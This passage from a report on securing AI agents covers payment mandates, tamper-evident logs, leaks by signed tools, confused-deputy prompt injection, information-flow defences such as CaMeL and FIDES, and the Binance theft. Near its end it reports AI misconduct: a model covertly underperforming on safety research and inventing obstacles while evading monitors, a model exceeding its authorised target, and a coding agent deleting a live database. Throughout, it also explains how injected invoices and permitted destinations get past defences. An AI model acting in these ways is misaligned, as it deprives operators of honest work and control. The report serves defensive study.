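The protection against reuse looks weaker because the specification relies on the agent, which may be hijacked, to follow the rule. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present another unless it gets a signed rejection of the first. This rule is meant to stop it from approving several purchases under one mandate. If a hijacked agent showed the same mandate to two merchants, each could find that its own purchase met the conditions. A credential provider that received both payment requests could notice and refuse the second, so it should keep its own record of used mandates.

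PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, is developing a way to share what a consumer authorised an agent to do. Merchants, card issuers and payment networks do not routinely exchange this information today.

### A hotel booking for up to €300

Suppose a traveller signs a mandate for one booking at a named hotel, for up to €300, within 24 hours. If the agent had the traveller's card instead, with €5,000 of credit left, a hijacker could spend all of it at any merchant that accepted the card. Under the mandate, the traveller can lose at most €300, and the money goes to the hotel. The agent could still book a non-refundable room for the wrong night.

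The 24-hour limit shortens the time in which a hijacked agent can use the mandate, but it does not reduce the €300 maximum per booking. If the agent can use the mandate n times, the largest loss in euros is the smaller of n × 300 and 5,000. Seventeen bookings are enough to reach the card's €5,000 limit, and an agent could make them in minutes.

| What the agent has | Largest loss | How it could happen |
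|---|---|---|
| The mandate as written | €300 | One useless booking |
| The same mandate, checked by two gateways with separate records | €600 | One booking through each gateway |
| The same mandate, reusable | €5,000 | 17 bookings within 24 hours |
| One booking at up to €300 a night, with no limit on nights | €5,000 | One long stay |
| One purchase of up to €300 from any merchant | €300 | The attacker poses as a merchant and keeps the money |
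| Permission to book "a reasonably priced hotel" | €5,000 | The gateway has no amount to check |
| The card | €5,000 | Purchases anywhere |

Allowing any merchant would leave the largest loss at €300 but make an attack much more attractive, because the attacker could collect the money. Removing the expiry date from a reusable mandate would let the losses resume whenever the traveller paid off the card. Ten valid mandates like the original would together expose the traveller to a loss of €3,000.

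Vague wording is hard to avoid because people's wishes are often vague. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. A program can check the price, but it can check the seats only if somebody has defined "close." If the merchant is unsure what the user wants, it can require the user to come back and confirm, though a dishonest merchant has no reason to do so.

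The €300 limit also depends on which payment credential the hotel receives. If the agent gives the hotel an ordinary card number, the hotel or a thief who breaks into its systems could charge the card again later. AP2 therefore requires the hotel's payment processor to verify that the credential is limited to this purchase.

### Logs as evidence

A gateway that refuses a payment prevents a loss. A log entry about a payment that went through can only help afterwards. An attacker or a dishonest employee may also try to alter the log. To make changes detectable, Mandato links its records in a hash chain, a method that Haber and Stornetta proposed for timestamping documents in 1991. Each record r gets a hash that also covers the previous record's hash:

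hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Changing record 40 in a log of 100 changes its hash and the hashes of the 60 records after it. But someone who controls the whole log can recompute all 61, so Mandato periodically sends a summary hash to an outside timestamp service. An auditor can then compare the log with the timestamped hashes.

The operator can still alter or remove records undetected until a checkpoint covers them. With hourly checkpoints and 12 tool calls a minute, up to 720 records are exposed at a time. A checkpoint every minute would reduce this to 12 but cost more. Racioppi acknowledges this gap and suggests shorter intervals or having a second party also sign the records.

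A reliable log helps a company find every payment by a compromised agent, support a claim for a refund and establish who approved what, but it can't retrieve customer data that the agent has sent to a stranger. US government guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), separates prevention from investigation, with technical controls in the preparation stage and evidence collection in the response stage. It covers incidents close to agent misbehavior, in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed.

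Signed evidence can also count against the person it was meant to protect. In a dispute, AP2's mandates and signed receipts can show what the user and each company saw. If the agent books a bad room that meets the traveller's conditions, the hotel can produce an accurate record signed by the traveller, even though the traveller would not have wanted the room.

### The cost of approving every action

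Having a person approve every action is rarely practical. If the accounts agent makes 12 tool calls a minute and each takes ten seconds to review, a person would need two minutes to approve one minute of its work. Requiring approval only for payments is more realistic. At 40 payments a day and one minute each, review takes 40 minutes a day and adds up to 10,000 requests over 250 working days. If one payment in 5,000 were fraudulent, the reviewer would have to notice two frauds among those 10,000 requests.

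NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that agents that ask for permission too often teach people to click "allow" without thinking. It compares this with "MFA bombing", in which an attacker sends repeated login requests until the victim approves one. An attacker who had a contractor's password used this method against Uber in 2022, and the contractor eventually approved a request.

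This is evidence that repeated prompts can wear people down, but it concerns login requests, and the post gives no measurements for agents. The problem could be worse with agents because most of their requests are legitimate, unlike a login request that nobody made, which is suspicious. Clicking "allow" is therefore usually correct, which strengthens the habit.

Companies that sell identity systems have also criticised constant approvals, although they have a commercial interest in the alternatives. In its comments to NIST, SpruceID (2026) promoted a model that avoids the friction of approving each interaction. On its blog, SpruceID proposes that an agent ask only when it needs more than its signed permissions allow, and that either a person or another authorised agent could approve the request. A second agent would not tire, but it might read the same malicious invoice and make the same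 mistake.

A mandate could let the gateway approve the accounts agent's payments of less than £100 to established suppliers. If those make up nine in ten of its payments, about four a day would be left for a person to review. A hijacked agent could still make small payments that nobody reviews, so these need their own daily limit. The requests left for a person may have to wait overnight or over a weekend. This delay hardly matters for most invoices, but it could make human approval unsuitable for an agent that has to block a cyberattack.

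### The NIST identity project

No official US guide yet explains how to build such a system, but in February 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) proposed a project that could produce one. In the concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to link that action to a person's approval. They also asked how to manage agents' keys, keep tamper-proof logs and limit the damage from prompt injection.

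The paper proposed adapting existing standards, including OAuth, which lets a user give software limited access to an account, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. The planned result is a practice guide based on working examples in NIST's laboratories. The first phase would cover agents inside organisations but not outside agents from untrusted sources, so it would suit the accounts agent better than a hotel that receives bookings from strangers' agents.

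NIST accepted comments on the paper until 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that two industry coalitions asked for narrow delegation and cryptographic proof of authorisation. NIST has since released a summary of the comments.

The August blog post, which also draws on the responses, criticises people for sharing their own passwords with agents, and organisations for giving agents long-lived tokens, overly broad access or a user's local account. Like macaroons, many such tokens work for anyone who copies them. The post recommends short-lived, narrowly limited credentials, and methods that make the sender prove it holds a key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

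The agent project has moved slowly. In November 2026 its NCCoE page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". SI stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now uses where the concept paper had "AI". NIST has replaced the fixed comment period with rolling feedback. A conference session that month still described the demonstration as planned, so organisations that want signed mandates now have to choose and test their own designs.

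## What an agent can still do with permitted tools

Suppose every program on the accounts agent's machine has a valid signature and an accurate build record, an administrator has approved each tool, and the agent signs its requests with its own key. A malicious tool could still leak the company's salary list, a hijacked agent could send a contract to a stranger, and a misbehaving agent could quietly do its job badly. To limit the harm, the company has to control what approved tools can reach and which data may influence which actions.

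### Signed tools that leak data

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi et al., 2026) examines what a malicious tool can do after it passes the signature check. It assumes the attacker controls the whole signed package, including its libraries, its declared list of destinations and all later updates. The tool also does its advertised job, so ordinary tests find nothing wrong, as with XZ Utils. The attacker may know how the defence works, publish several cooperating tools and own any server the tools contact. But the attacker does not control the operating system's kernel, the organisation's rules on who may see what, or the broker that carries the tools' network requests.

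Suppose the accounts agent's invoice reader uses an outside text-recognition service. The company allows the reader to send invoices to this service but not salary data, although the agent sometimes gives the reader a salary sheet. A destination allowlist can stop the reader from contacting any other server, but it does not control which documents the reader sends to the permitted one, so a malicious reader could send the salary sheet there.

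Aun and colleagues tested this weakness against MCPGuard-Dynamic, an open-source defence from Meta that restricts the files and servers a tool can reach. The defence blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted server in every trial when its kernel-level controls were on. But a signed text-recognition tool leaked confidential documents to the permitted service in all three trials under each of seven configurations. The defence worked as designed, because it controls where a tool can send data but not which data it sends.

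The researchers then used a language model to generate 91 working malicious variants of a note-reading tool. A destination allowlist stopped all 71 variants that sent data to an unlisted server and none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted one. The allowlist's overall success rate of 78% means little, because it depends on how many variants of each type the researchers generated. An attacker who knew about the allowlist would choose a permitted destination.

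Inspecting the tools before approval did not work well either. The researchers also wrote 52 malicious releases by hand. After they disguised the code, an automatic scan flagged only one release. A short trial run with decoy data flagged 28, so a company that relied on it would have approved the other 24.

### A separate copy of the tool for each destination

Aun and colleagues propose a remedy called germline execution, which limits the data that a tool's code receives instead of trying to judge the code. The organisation gives each item x a label ℓ(x), such as "finance" or "HR", and gives each destination d a clearance c(d), the set of labels it may see. The copy of the tool that serves d receives only these items:

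V(d) = {x : ℓ(x) ⊆ c(d)}

If the agent gives the invoice reader an invoice and a salary sheet in one call, the process works as follows:

1. The host has already started the reader in a clean process that never receives user data.
2. The host works out that the recognition service may see only the invoice, while the agent may see both documents.
3. It makes a temporary copy of the clean process, gives it the invoice and lets it contact the service.
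4. It makes another copy with both documents. This copy can return a result to the agent, but the broker does not deliver its requests to the service.
5. The host deletes each copy when it finishes.

The malicious code still runs, but the copy that can reach the service doesn't have the salary sheet. The next call starts from the clean process again, so the tool can't keep the salary sheet in memory and send it later. A tool that needs to keep data between calls has to store it through the broker, which labels it.

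The researchers ran 51 attack cases three times under each of six arrangements, for 153 runs per arrangement:

| Defence | Runs with a detected leak |
|---|---|
| Signature and pinned publisher key | 114 (74.5%) |
| The same, plus labels on the tool's output | 108 (70.6%) |
| The same, plus limits on files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
| The same, plus a new process for every call | 15 (9.8%) |
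| Germline execution with one copy per call, holding all the data | 9 (5.9%) |
| Full germline execution | 0 |

The researchers wrote both the attacks and the defence, so zero leaks in 153 runs says little about attacks they did not think of. Their proof is stronger evidence. It shows that what a destination receives cannot depend on the contents of documents it may not see, whatever the tool's code does. The proof assumes that:

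- each copy can communicate only through the broker;
- the clean process really contains no user data;
- the kernel, the broker, the labels and the signature check all work correctly;
- document names and other details of the call are not secret;
- the host treats a server's reply as if it contained anything that server may see.

The proof does not cover timing leaks, in which one copy signals to another by how long it takes. Running the copies one after another reduced this channel to at most 0.61 bits per second in the researchers' tests. At that rate, a tool that ran all day could pass on about 6.6 kilobytes, enough for a few hundred passwords.

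The delay is modest. A call that needs one copy takes 10 to 49 milliseconds, and each further copy adds about 56 milliseconds. Four official MCP servers worked without changes. The host can't copy tools that run on another company's machines, so it has to give their replies the most restrictive label that could apply. In one test, this blocked three public posts by an honest tool, while ordinary labels blocked one post.

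Germline execution prevents only data leaks. It may not stop a payment program from paying the wrong account or a file tool from deleting a folder, because neither action has to reveal confidential data. Limits on the actions themselves, like those in a mandate, have to cover these cases.

### Isolation and narrow permissions

The assumption that a tool can communicate only through the broker depends on isolation. An organisation isolates a program by running it in an environment, such as a container or a virtual machine, where it can reach only the files, servers and keys the organisation allows. Isolation also limits the damage that code run by an approved interpreter can do.

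Many MCP servers have no such protection. *Securing AI Agent Execution* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) reports that they often run with all the operating system privileges of the agent that started them. The paper's system, AgentBound, gives each server a list of permissions modelled on those of Android apps, such as reading files, deleting files or using the network, and blocks everything else. It adds an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds. For the accounts agent, the invoice reader might have access to one folder and one outside service. The database client might be able to use the supplier table but not the internet, and the payment program might be able to connect to the bank but not open documents.

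Bühler and colleagues generated these lists automatically from the servers' source code and sent 96 to the developers for review. The developers who replied considered 80.9% of their lists correct. If a server contains malicious code, an automatically generated list may include the access that code uses, so a reviewer still has to ask why, for example, a currency converter needs to read files.

### The confused deputy

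Narrow permissions for each tool are less effective when an outsider controls the agent, because the agent can use all its tools. Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. The same folder contained the billing records. A user without permission to change those records named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

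The compiler was acting for both the user who requested the output and the operator who wanted statistics. It used the operator's permission to carry out the user's request, and the operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to the folder. The compiler was not malicious, and nobody had stolen its permission.

An agent with mail and file tools can leak confidential data even when both tools are permitted. Suppose an employee asks it to summarise the morning's mail, and a message from a stranger contains text that makes the agent attach a confidential contract to its reply. The stranger has no permission to read the contract, but the agent does. Both tools have valid signatures, receive their requests from an authorised agent, and work correctly.

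Hardy proposed that the user supply permission to write to the output file along with its name. The compiler would then have used the user's permission for the output, and the operating system would have refused to overwrite the billing records. Similarly, an agent could carry out any request caused by the stranger's message with only the stranger's permissions, which don't include reading the contract. But it is hard to work out which text caused a request, because the model processes the employee's instruction and the stranger's message together.

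### Combinations of harmless tools

The file tool in this example can't send anything outside the company, and the mail tool can't open files, so an administrator who reviewed them separately could reasonably approve both. But an agent with both tools could read a file and email its contents outside the company.

If an agent has r tools that read private data and s tools that can send data outside, it has r × s possible routes for a leak. An administrator who approves six reading tools and four sending tools therefore allows 24 routes. Approving one more sending tool would add six, which is easy to miss when the requested tool looks harmless.

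Malicious tools can also work together. Aun and colleagues tested two servers, one of which obtained confidential data and left it for the other to send. The pair leaked data in all three trials even with signatures, labels, destination limits and a new process for every call, but germline execution stopped them.

The simplest defence is to split the work between agents, so that the agent that reads contracts cannot send anything outside the company. This is practical for some jobs, but emailing a summary of a contract to the other party requires an agent to both read the contract and send information outside the company.

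### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026) reports that most of the money left within about 20 minutes, according to the analysis firm TRM. TRM attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking unit, but North Korea denies responsibility.

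*Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports the company's own account of the campaign, which began in June when an engineer downloaded malware while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Binance detected the malware and replaced the device, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's team. They later combined fake job interviews, more malware, "compromised internal AI tooling" and an advanced method of authorising transactions. *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets.

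Binance's published account does not explain how the attackers took control of the AI tools. They may have used prompt injection, or an employee's account in the ordinary way, which would not be a confused-deputy attack. Either way, the tools belonged to Binance and had internal access that the attackers wanted, and an allowlist would have correctly allowed them to run. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post in November that the AI tool was the only new element in the attack. The theft is therefore good evidence that attackers will use a victim's own AI tools, but poor evidence of how much they needed those tools to steal the money.

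### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control addresses the confused deputy problem by labeling each piece of data with its source and who may read it. Software outside the model keeps these labels and checks them before each tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind that they built at Microsoft.

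FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. When it combines several pieces, the result is untrusted if any piece was, and only people who could read every piece may read the result. For example, if the finance manager and the lawyer may read a contract, and the finance manager and a supplier may read an email, only the finance manager may read a summary of both.

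FIDES enforces two basic rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to it.
- The agent may send data only to people who may read it.

If a message combines n items with permitted readers S₁ to Sₙ, the second rule requires its recipients R to satisfy:

R ⊆ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

This rule stops the agent from sending the contract to the stranger, even if the stranger's message has completely misled the model. But it would not stop a fraudulent payment, which may contain nothing secret. Preventing that depends on the rule about trusted data.

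### One invoice under three systems

Suppose the finance manager asks the accounts agent to pay this morning's invoice from a named supplier, using the account number in the supplier database. The invoice is for £1,200, and somebody has hidden an instruction in it for the agent to pay a different account. The company trusts the manager's request and the database, but not the invoice.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates planning from reading. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains clearly how it works. A planning model receives only the manager's request and writes a short program to read the invoice, extract the amount, look up the account and pay. An interpreter runs the program and uses a quarantined model, which can't call tools, to extract the amount. The interpreter labels the amount with its source and permitted readers,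 then checks those labels against a policy before paying. The hidden text never reaches the planning model, so it can't add a step to the program or change the account.

FIDES lets the planning model work step by step but hides untrusted data from it. The model receives a variable name in place of the invoice's text and can pass that variable to a tool. It can also query an isolated model for a restricted answer, such as yes or no. If the planning model reads the invoice directly, FIDES marks the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks the payment.

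Costa and colleagues consider a yes-or-no answer unlikely to deliver a prompt injection because it carries only one bit. That is reasonable, but one bit can still be enough for fraud, such as a false "yes" when the question is whether an invoice matches the order.

*Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) proposes provenance binding, which here tracks the origin of data rather than software. It covers tools that extract hidden or encoded content, such as text from a scanned image. When such a tool returns the invoice's text, the layer that carries MCP messages signs a label marking the text as untrusted and records the text's arrival in a ledger that the agent can't change. Before a payment, the layer traces everything that contributed to the request and blocks the payment if any source was untrusted.

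The ledger is necessary because a valid signature on a label is not enough. Yocam and colleagues tested a compromised agent that presented a genuine "trusted" label from unrelated data. A system that checked only the label's signature would have allowed the action, but the layer blocked it because its ledger showed that untrusted text had also entered the conversation.

The three systems treat the same invoice differently:

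| Event | CaMeL | FIDES | Provenance binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text names another account | Planning model never reads it | Planning model sees only a variable, or FIDES blocks the payment | Layer blocks the payment |
| Invoice states a false amount | Depends on whether the policy accepts an amount from an invoice | Depends on the policy in the same way | Layer blocks the payment |
| Invoice is honest | Pays if the policy accepts the amount | Pays if the policy accepts the amount | Layer blocks the payment until someone authorised releases the value |

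The amount has to come from the invoice, so a policy that refuses all untrusted values would prevent the agent from paying any invoice. The company could accept amounts that match a purchase order in its own records, and ask a person about any that don't match.

### Protection and lost usefulness

Researchers often test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with prompt injections in the data. In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the FIDES policies on, none did. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agents completed when nobody attacked them:

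| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers some of the usefulness that strict policies remove, but it still fails on nearly half of the banking tasks. Some of these failures are intentional, because the task requires the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file. Others occur because the model confuses the variables. A stronger model, o1, raised the travel result from 41% to 68%, so current models would probably do better than the results in the table.

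CaMeL shows a similar trade-off. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 but let some attacks through. *SecureClaw* used its own adaptation of CaMeL, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to CaMeL.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested CaMeL with and without its policies on the banking tasks, using two newer models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. Without policies, CaMeL completed 66 of 96 ordinary tasks, and 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded. With policies, it completed 36 ordinary tasks, and none of 588 attack runs succeeded. CaMeL's separation of planning from reading therefore stopped most of the attacks without the policies. Adding them reduced the attack success rate from 0.8% to zero but nearly halved the number of ordinary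 tasks completed.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 0.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 55%. The successes were not independent, because some tasks were much more vulnerable than others. But a company that accepts invoices from anyone should expect repeated attempts, so the policies are probably worthwhile for payments.

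Attackers can also falsify data, like the amount on the invoice, without giving the agent any instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that 23.1% of such attacks succeeded against CaMeL with its normal policies. None succeeded in its strict mode, which also tracks how untrusted data affects the choice of steps. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real workplaces than for a benchmark.

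In Yocam and colleagues' tests, provenance binding reduced the success rate of 24 attacks from 100% to zero, while two text scanners each let through 15 of the 24. It also blocked one of three legitimate tasks, the payment of an invoice whose number came from a scanned image. When an authorised person or policy could approve a logged release of that number, the agent completed all three tasks and provenance binding still blocked the attack. The tests were very small and used one small model. The protection also depends on a complete list of the tools that extract content. When the researchers left one off the list, the attack succeeded.

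*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version increased the amount of text the models processed by a factor of 1.88. The FIDES version increased it by a factor of 29.6 because it sent the whole history to the planning model at every step. CaMeL also needs a description of each tool's output format, since the planning model writes its program before seeing any results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this as a modest job that the operator has to do only once.

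All this relies on correct labels. Garby and colleagues found places where CaMeL's software failed to track them, then built an alternative and used the proof checker Lean to prove that its label tracking is correct. A malicious tool can also cause data to be mislabelled. Aun and colleagues gave CaMeL a tool that returned a private email from an earlier call. CaMeL labelled the reply public, and its policy would have let the agent send it to an untrusted recipient. This happened only because the operator had listed the tool as having no side effects, which is an easy mistake with a signed tool from a trusted publisher.

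### When the user delegates the decision

Suppose the manager says, "Pay this invoice as it instructs." The account number now comes from the invoice too. If an attacker has changed the number, the agent does what the manager asked and pays the attacker.

Garby and colleagues saw this case in their own system. Only 2 of 1,296 attack runs succeeded, and both involved a task to read a file and make the payment it described. The system lets the planning model approve specified untrusted data in advance, and the model had approved the file. Without that option, the system blocked the attack but could not do the legitimate task. The same case was one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation.

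A rule about where data came from cannot distinguish an honest invoice from a fraudulent one when both arrive by the same route. The company needs a second source to verify the invoice, such as the supplier database or a phone call to a number it already has. Accounts departments already use such checks against fraud, and they are still needed when an agent handles the invoices.

### Poor work within the rules

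A misbehaving agent may cause harm without receiving any untrusted data. Bühler and colleagues mention a coding agent that deleted a live database at the software company Replit when nobody was supposed to make changes. Empty inputs had confused the agent, which had access to the database. It did not need the ability to delete a live database, and narrower permissions would have prevented it from doing so.

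Allowlists and signed provenance are much less useful when an agent does too little. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research into making models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

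OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work, but did not find the exact cause. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI concedes that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. But the model hid its poor work instead of refusing, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

The same model did well on a test of whether it would exceed its authority. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A company that measured only forbidden actions would have considered GPT-6 Astra the safer model and had no warning about its poor work.

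An enforcement point that can refuse a bad payment still can't make an agent try harder. If the accounts agent marks some difficult invoices as unreadable when it could have read them, it makes no payment request for them, so the gateway has nothing to check. Other checks find no problem either, because the invoice reader is genuine, the agent's key is valid, and no data has gone anywhere it shouldn't.

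The company would have to measure the work itself, for example by including invoices for which it already knows the right answer. Small differences take many examples to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a difference between 10% and 16%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of items needed in each group is about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.84) / (0.16 − 0.10)² ≈ 490

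At 40 invoices a day, two groups of 490 invoices would take about five weeks. The company also has to know which groups to compare. OpenAI could compare safety research with capabilities research because its staff already suspected a difference, but the accounts agent might be neglecting one supplier, currency or type of dispute.

A person or a different model could recheck a random sample of the invoices that the agent marked unreadable. Another copy of the same model could also do this, but it may share the agent's reluctance. Suppliers provide some help too, because they will complain if the company doesn't pay them. A team that uses an agent for safety research may have nobody outside the team to point out what is missing.
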